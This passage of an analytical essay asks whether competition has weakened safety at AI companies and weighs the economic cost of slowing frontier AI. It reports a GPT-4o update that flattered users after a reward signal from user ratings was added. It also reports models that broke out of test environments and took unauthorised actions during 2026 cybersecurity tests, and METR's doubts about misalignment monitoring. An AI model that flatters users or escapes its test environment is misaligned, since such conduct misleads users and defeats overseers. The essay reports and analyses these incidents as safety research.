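A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report the test result to the FAA or its customers, and the rules did not require it to.

The FAA had let Boeing employees carry out some safety checks on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of these employees raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS in 2016, including the danger of faulty sensor data, but didn't tell the FAA. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts in several cases. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of those who answered believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated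 too much work to industry.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough from the company. A company can therefore follow the rules and still sell a dangerous product if the regulator depends on it for information.

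The crashes also show how easily people can miss the warnings that gradual release is supposed to provide. The day before the first crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit knew which switches would stop MCAS from moving the controls, and the crew landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew didn't know what had worked. All 189 people on their flight died. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX for more than four months, until a second crash killed 157 people and the FAA grounded it.

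Closer scrutiny before approval may improve safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors that had longer operating-licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. The link held after adjustment for many other differences, but it doesn't prove that the longer reviews made the reactors safer.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Judging by these industries, the profit motive seems to protect safety best when outsiders can see a failure and trace it to a company, when an independent regulator can act on it, and when the company bears the loss.

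| | Failures visible and traceable | Independent regulator | Losses fall on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Accidents are hard to hide | Yes, perhaps strictest for the largest | Largely |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes for small failures | Yes, with power to shut plants | Yes for shutdowns, only partly for a catastrophe |
| Insured banks in the 1980s | Often only after risks go wrong | Weaker than in the 1990s | Partly, because the insurer pays depositors |
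| Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly after the crashes | Too dependent on Boeing | Yes, but years after key decisions |
| Frontier AI | For some failures | Incomplete | Mostly for smaller failures |

Market pressure is likely to improve ordinary reliability more than protection against misuse. A customer notices when an AI agent deletes the wrong files, and usually knows which company supplied the agent. But if somebody uses a model to plan an attack, investigators may never find out which model it was, especially if the attacker downloaded it and ran it privately. Harm that builds up slowly, such as a heavy user's growing dependence on a chatbot, is also hard to attribute.

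Independent regulation remains unfinished. In November 2026, Amodei was still proposing a framework for American legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, outside experts with "employee-like access" to a company. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and he says the White House has advocated similar steps across the industry. Evaluators could find problems that the public can't see. But Boeing's experience suggests that, besides access, they need to be able to report bad news without the company's permission, and that somebody outside the company needs the power to act on it.

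AI companies lose money when they have to withdraw a faulty product, so they have a reason to prevent many common failures. Whether this also reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how closely small and large failures are related. An agent that ignores minor instructions may be an early warning of one that could do serious harm. But training a chatbot to avoid embarrassing jokes probably gives little evidence about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In the worst outcomes, the harm could also far exceed what the company could lose.

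AI companies also differ from nuclear operators in how they make money. A reactor's owner profits from keeping the same machine running for decades, so preventing a breakdown protects revenue. An AI model may lose its lead within a year or two, so its developer needs to release the next one. In this respect, the developer is more like Boeing responding to the A320neo than like a power plant operator. Market pressure is most likely to favour safety once a model is on sale and a failure would interrupt revenue, and least likely to do so just before release, when safety work is delaying the sale.

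## What the record of the AI companies shows

Showing that growth has reduced safety requires evidence that a company's testing or safeguards got weaker and that rivals, investors or customers were the reason. Weaker testing is usually easier to document than the reason for it.

### From months of testing to days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to test new models for safety. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, but some testers now had less than a week. One of them called this reckless and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less", quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

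Sources close to the work also cited commercial pressure, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. But they spoke anonymously, and testers who see a deadline don't always know why managers chose it. People who are unhappy with a company are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2024, did speak under his own name, saying when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central recalled his remark when the Financial Times story came out.

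OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, came out four days after the story and suggests a more innocent explanation. It says that OpenAI can now improve models more often and with less new training, so the company needs automated tests that fit a faster schedule, with occasional deeper studies by experts. If each new model is a smaller step, it may need less testing than GPT-4 did. Automation also makes the number of days a poor measure of how much testing a company does. Ten people who each check 100 answers a day need 100 days to check 100,000 answers, while a program might do it in an afternoon.

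But some tests can't be hurried. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. OpenAI treats any one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do. Less time for testing therefore shrinks the safety margin, even if the model proves harmless.

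Fifteen months later, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that outside testers had described similar problems at several companies. In some cases they had days instead of weeks to run their tests. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. If a thorough test needs 50,000 answers and the limit is 5,000 a day, a tester with five days can finish only half of it.

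Companies' hurry to release explains only part of this. Tests have become more expensive because they use more computing power, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws. These cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

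Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, blamed the short deadlines and limited access on companies letting testers in voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". A law could change that, and in June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models and letting the government block a dangerous release. Even with more time, tests just before release wouldn't catch everything, because a misaligned model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, pointed out. Some evaluators want outside tests to start during training.

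### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

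Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the new framework. Some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. But OpenAI had said that it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, whatever its rivals did.

Suppose that safeguards could be scored out of 100, that OpenAI requires 80, and that a rival releases a similar model at 40. The clause would let OpenAI go down to 41. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by going lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. The clause therefore stops companies from undercutting each other endlessly, but it lets the least careful company set the minimum for all the others.

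The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. If a rival's model has already created a 5% chance of disaster, another company can say that the 0.2 percentage points its own release adds are hardly meaningful, even though ten companies reasoning this way would add two points in total.

Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, considers how much risk other companies' models already pose.

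The framework's text shows that rivals' behaviour can lower OpenAI's standards, but not that the motive is commercial. OpenAI's stated reason is that its safeguards achieve less once people can do the same harm with another developer's model, and a charity could give the same reason. OpenAI plausibly also wanted to avoid losing customers to a less careful rival, but this is an inference. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its standards but doesn't require it to, and if OpenAI follows its own rules, the public will know when it uses the clause.

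### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy it had long offered as a model for the industry. In the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

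The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

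Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high either. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. A single company might also be unable to build some of the protections that future models will need. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

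Williams and Freund describe another problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model was dangerous could have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. Commercial pressure of this kind would be hard for outsiders to detect, because it would affect the risk assessment before it affected any safeguard.

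The change was smaller in practice than the headlines suggested. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and the old policy had a little-noticed escape clause that let the company relax its standards if rivals had weaker ones. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They think the important difference is that Anthropic now starts from looser requirements and tightens them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead, instead of starting from strict ones.

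The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they apply only in particular circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
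| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together in the race and at least one of them is careless. Models of an AI race predict the most danger in that situation, which is also when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. But it already had that freedom, which doesn't oblige it to pause when it would rather continue.

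This is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the evidence comes from Anthropic's own statements. Those statements don't show that Anthropic has released any model with weaker safeguards as a result, or that it wanted the change for the money. Anthropic does acknowledge in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but it does so to explain why it will publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them. Still, commercial and safety motives are hard to separate in a company that believes the world is safer with it at the frontier. It needs revenue to stay there, so almost anything that protects revenue can also look good for safety.

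Earlier changes to the policy need separate explanations. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of well, so the change may have improved safety. In May 2025, the month it activated its security measures, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people those measures had to stop. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. A sceptic may suspect that the company weakened the requirement because it would soon have to meet it, but that is an inference from the timing.

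### The chatbot that flattered its users

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when that was bad for them. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began to restore the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

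A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

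For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 6, but on a new signal based on user ratings, the honest answer scores 3 and the flattering one scores 8.

| Weight given to users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 6.8 |

At 20%, training favours the honest answer. At 40%, it favours the flattering one, although nobody has decided that flattery is good.

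OpenAI also had a chance to catch the problem before release, because some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its other evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. It released the new version because of the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

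This is strong evidence that OpenAI let customers' approval outweigh a warning from its own experts. The link to revenue is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't mention a sales target or a rival's release in its account. A public library with no profit motive could make the same mistake if it trained a chatbot on readers' ratings. Still, a company that earns money when people come back has a particular reason to treat their approval as success. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users like the model.

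The episode also somewhat supports the case for learning from gradual release, because OpenAI noticed the fault within days and could reverse it. But this fault showed up in ordinary conversations, so the episode is less reassuring about faults that would appear only when somebody tried to build a weapon.

### Whether haste caused the break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

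The companies don't mention haste in their explanations. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, it had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in setting up another company's test environment had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic called this a "failure of operational security", TechSpot reported. A company can make such a mistake without being in a hurry, so blaming haste would require evidence, for example that somebody skipped a check of the test environment to meet a deadline.

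The way Anthropic found its July incidents suggests that its testing had outgrown its supervision. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 past test runs. It announced them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Only six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, so someone who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic was therefore running far more tests than people could read, and its automatic monitoring had apparently not flagged the incidents. Rivalry may be why it ran so many tests so quickly, but a cautious company might also run many.

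While the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute had deliberately given it internet access. The institute doesn't sell products or compete with other companies, so such an incident can happen without commercial pressure on the tester. The incident doesn't show whether Anthropic would have trained a better-behaved model if it had taken longer.

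METR may be able to report more, because Anthropic has agreed to let it investigate the company's incidents independently for at least eight weeks, with access to the test records and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

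In the bridge example, this would be like learning that the bridge has stood mainly because no heavy lorry has crossed it yet.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

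METR's review is good evidence that Anthropic's safety margin is thin and hard to measure, but it isn't evidence about the cause. METR did not find that Anthropic would have had better monitoring if it had faced less competition, and the science of detecting misalignment is immature everywhere. The most the review supports about growth is that if Anthropic keeps making its models more capable at the present rate, its methods for judging their risk will have to improve quickly.

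### What companies have given up for safety

The same companies have sometimes given up revenue to be cautious. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so that they could repair their systems first. It could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay. Amodei has said that the company also gave up early sales when it held back the first version of Claude.

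It is unclear how much revenue Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos. Restricting access can suit a company that doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone, and a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Anthropic has since found a way to restrict dangerous uses while keeping most customers. In November 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and let organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model.

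Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement allows a wide range of military uses.

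The dispute shows that a company can turn down a powerful customer on principle. It also supports Anthropic's argument that one company's restraint may achieve little if a rival takes the work. Consumers made up for some of the loss, as Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause at about the same time, so it was resisting commercial pressure in one area while conceding to competition in another.

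Companies have also published unflattering information about themselves. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that the company's misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a revised version three weeks later. OpenAI publishes its findings on severe risks with each frontier model, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025).

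These reports are sometimes poor. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. But METR could find this only because Anthropic had shown it the report and some unpublished material. Critics have much less to examine when a company publishes nothing, so the public record may make the more open companies look worse than the secretive ones.

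Publishing a report costs far less than delaying a model by six months. Anthropic's years of research into what happens inside its models, which had no commercial use at first, also cost far less than such a delay. Anthropic says that its old policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it could do this alone "at reasonable costs". It expects the protections for more capable models to be much more expensive. The record is therefore good evidence that companies will pay moderate amounts for safety, but it contains few cases in which a company accepted a large loss, and those mostly involve Anthropic.

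### Why the cause is hard to establish

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in April 2025 without rivals. Hausman could compare nuclear reactors that had entered a competitive market with others that had not, but the leading AI companies all face strong competition at the same time, and no similar company develops frontier models without it.

Comparing a company with its own past doesn't isolate the effect of commercial pressure. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT had shown how large the market for chatbots was, and tested it for six months. It tested o3 for only days in 2025, when it had several strong competitors. Commercial pressure could have shortened testing, but OpenAI had also automated many tests, gained experience and started to release models more often, and any of these could have had the same effect.

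Incident counts are also misleading unless we know how many chances the models had to misbehave. If a company increases its test runs from 10,000 to 140,000 and its models misbehave at the same rate, it will have 14 times as many incidents without having become more careless. Counts can also rise because more capable models can get into systems that older ones couldn't, or because companies disclose more incidents once a rival has disclosed one.

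A rival's surprise release could provide a better comparison. Suppose two companies each plan 30 days of testing for their next model. A rival then releases a product that competes directly with the first company's model but hardly affects the second. If the first company tests for 18 days and the second for 28, the second company's two-day cut would reflect other changes in the industry, and the difference between the companies suggests that the rival's release shortened the first company's testing by about 10 days. With so few frontier companies, one such event would prove little, but twenty or thirty might show a pattern.

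Outsiders can't make that comparison today, because companies rarely publish their original testing schedules. The information that would help differs from case to case.

| Case | Records that could reveal the cause |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter testing | Planned and actual dates for each test, and any reason given for moving them |
| GPT-4o update | Notes of the release decision, and what managers expected a delay to cost |
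| Anthropic's promise to pause | Internal estimates of what keeping the promise would have cost in money and time |
| Break-ins during tests | Checks that staff planned but did not do, and the deadlines they were working to |

Industry-wide figures would also be useful, such as the share of staff and computing power that each company gives to safety, and the number of serious faults that testers find in the last week before release. If testers are still finding many new faults when their time runs out, the company has probably stopped too early, but if they are finding almost none, a short test may have been long enough. Companies would also need to report how often managers overrule requests for more testing time.

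Companies have reasons to keep some of this secret, since a rival can use a testing schedule to estimate when the next model will come out. They could give the records to an independent body that publishes only totals, or they could publish the records themselves a year later, when the model is no longer at the frontier.

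## Whether slower frontier development means giving up growth

Supporters and opponents of a slowdown often assume that safety measures reduce growth. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Collison, 2025), a podcast interview, John Collison of the payments company Stripe asked whether the biggest risk from AI was that people would slow it down and miss out on the prosperity it could bring. Amodei thought moving too fast was the greater danger, but he accepted that caution would reduce growth. He suggested that the economy could grow by 9% a year instead of 10% and "buy insurance against all of these risks".

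The effect of slower frontier development on growth depends on whether growth comes mainly from new models or from wider use of existing ones. When a company delays its next model, its customers keep the models they have, and most American firms still use those lightly or not at all.

### Better models and wider use

AI can raise output through frontier progress, in which developers such as Anthropic train more capable models. It can also raise output through diffusion, in which more people and businesses use existing models. For example, a hospital might start using a year-old model to draft discharge letters.

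New technologies can take decades to spread. Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories at the end of the century, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share reached about half around 1920. Factory owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine, and the big rise in productivity came in the 1920s. If engineers had stopped improving motors in 1900, factories could probably still have made productivity gains for years with the motors already on sale.

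A rough calculation shows how much growth diffusion might add. Suppose today's models could cut the cost of half of all work by a fifth, but businesses use them for only 5% of all work. Extending them to the other 45% would cut total costs by about 9%, so the same resources would produce about 10% more. Spread over ten years, that would add about one percentage point to annual growth.

Published estimates of how much AI will raise productivity vary widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu assumed that businesses would profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save 14.4% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of only 0.66% over the decade. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs had estimated in 2023 that widespread adoption could raise annual productivity growth by nearly 1.5 percentage points for ten years. Both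 estimates predate today's much more capable models, so Acemoglu's probably understates the gains those models could bring.

Even one extra percentage point a year would be a large gain for a country used to growth of 2%, and the argument from stability requires only steady growth. But the gain from diffusion ends once everyone who can use a model does so. People who expect growth of 20 to 30% a year from machines that nobody has built yet will therefore think a slowdown at the frontier sacrifices a lot of growth, while people who expect AI to resemble electricity will think it sacrifices little. However, AI that could do almost any job could also do far more harm than today's models, so the people who expect the most growth from it also have the most reason to want good safeguards first.

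### Gradual adoption when harm is irreversible

Diffusion has risks of its own. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models an economy with many industries and a new technology that is more productive than the old one and improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

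A simpler example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, an industry that adopts it now gains 1 unit a year for 20 years. After one year, everyone finds out whether it is safe. An industry that waits until then loses a year of benefits but avoids any harm, so its expected gain is 0.8 × 19, or 15.2 units.

| Harm if the technology is dangerous | Expected gain from adopting now | Expected gain from waiting a year |
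|---|---|---|
| 3 units, because the industry can switch back | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| 30 units, because it can't | 10.0 | 15.2 |

An industry should adopt the technology now if people can undo the harm it might cause there, and otherwise wait. Adoption across the economy is then gradual.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be best to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly when the damage it could do rises in proportion to its productivity. Companies that don't bear all of the damage adopt too quickly. A single tax or rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough, because some industries could do much more harm than others.

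The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If a fault appears only when people use an AI system, nobody will discover it during a year without use, and a trial in a few low-risk industries would be better. The model is also less useful for dangers that arise before release, such as the break-ins of 2026, because it concerns adoption.

### Building defences first

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued that inventors should prioritize and speed up technologies that protect people, including vaccines, secure software, resilient infrastructure and tools for spotting false information. He called this approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". He expects free societies to do better when defending is easier than attacking.

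Air filtration is a good example. If each person with a new virus infects 1.8 others on average, filters and ventilation that halve transmission would lower that to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. The filters work whether the virus came from a bat or from somebody using an AI model, and nobody has to identify the source first. They reduce the worst harm a misused model could do, so society's safety margin grows even if the developer does nothing.

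This approach need not reduce growth, because the companies that make filters and secure software produce output like any others. But some of the benefits go to people who don't pay for them. For example, a shop that cleans its air can't charge the people its customers would otherwise have infected. Governments or donors would therefore have to pay for part of the work.

Many tools also serve both attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, which is why Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Filters and better software also might not stop a misaligned AI far more capable than people. Buterin therefore combines faster defence with the ability to slow AI down. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested making AI companies and users liable for harm and, if that wasn't enough, building a way to cut the world's AI computing power by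 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running.

### What a delay costs

Amodei's 9% and 10% make the cost of a slowdown easier to calculate. Starting from an output of 100, an economy reaches these levels after ten years:

| Growth per year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 122 |
| 9% | 237 |
| 10% | 259 |

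After ten years of 9% growth, output is about 8.7% lower than it would have been at 10%. People reach the same level of wealth roughly a year later, and they are still almost twice as rich as they would have been at 2%. If growth then returns to 10%, the gap stays at about 8.7%. If it remains at 9%, the gap widens to about 17% after twenty years.

A one-off delay, by contrast, moves the whole path of growth to a later date. If output grows by 10% a year, a 90-day delay makes it about 2.3% lower at any later date. The loss is about 0.5% if growth is 2%, and 5.4% if growth is 25%. These figures assume that output doesn't grow during the delay. If diffusion alone kept output growing by 5% a year while frontier progress stopped, the loss would be only about 1.1% in an economy that would otherwise grow by 10%.

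The American economy produces about $85,000 per person, so a loss of 2.3% is almost $2,000 per person in the first year and more each year after that. Over ten years of 10% growth, the losses add up to about $33,000 per person, without discounting later ones. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so a delay would have to lower each person's risk of death by about a third of a percentage point to be worth $33,000 per person.

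Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei told Collison that members of his family had died of diseases that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If medicine developed with AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by 90 days would lead to about 1.5 million more deaths. There are more than 8 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.02 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 0.09 points. Surveyed AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for the risk of extinction, so by their estimates even a small proportional reduction would be enough.

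These sums count a death at 85 the same as a death at 5, which understates what people would lose in an extinction. They also leave out any gain from much longer lives, which would increase the harm from delay. The largest uncertainty, however, is whether waiting would reduce the risk at all. A ninety-day delay may be worthwhile if developers use it to improve their safeguards, but it would do harm with no benefit if they did nothing or if a more careless rival took the lead.

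Slowing frontier development may also delay new medicines by less than the calculation assumes. Scientists could keep using existing models, and any drug they found would still need years of trials.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Under the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026, a company that trains a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait longer. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones even faster. The wait would delay later models, but it would not itself stop the company from selling the new one, so businesses and hospitals could use it immediately.

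Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

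The waiting period adds much less time than Amodei hoped for. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

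The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work four times as fast as people alone, and the new one five times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, they do 240 days' worth of work instead of 300. Once they have the new model, they can do the missing 60 days' worth in 12 days. Each wait delays the company by a fraction of its length, although the delays add up over many models.

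*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, gives similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

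Delaying the whole economy by the 126 days in Gould and Bostock's result would cost about 3.2% of output at 10% growth. The wait is fairly cheap, but it protects against only a small part of the danger unless the agency makes it much longer.

The waiting period also does little to reduce the gain from rushing. If company A finishes its model a month before company B and both must wait 90 days, A still gets to use its model a month before B. In the earlier game with two companies and one prize, the easiest way to make caution worthwhile was to lower a rushing company's chance of winning. An equal waiting period for everyone would barely change that chance.

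Another part of Amodei's plan could change it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Amodei wants to bar companies from crossing certain thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety and security. A company that reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready would have to stop while its rivals caught up. Hurrying to the threshold would then gain it very little, and it would have a reason to compete on safety instead.

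### Limits measured by perplexity

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits of this kind on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

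Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model repeatedly guesses the next piece of a text. Its loss on each guess depends on the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct piece)

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely answers. If the probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that training a good predictor produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mainly put it to use. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) includes OpenAI's own scores, even though competitors can see from them where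 the company stands.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's scores in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he sees three weaknesses in using it as the basis for a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes.

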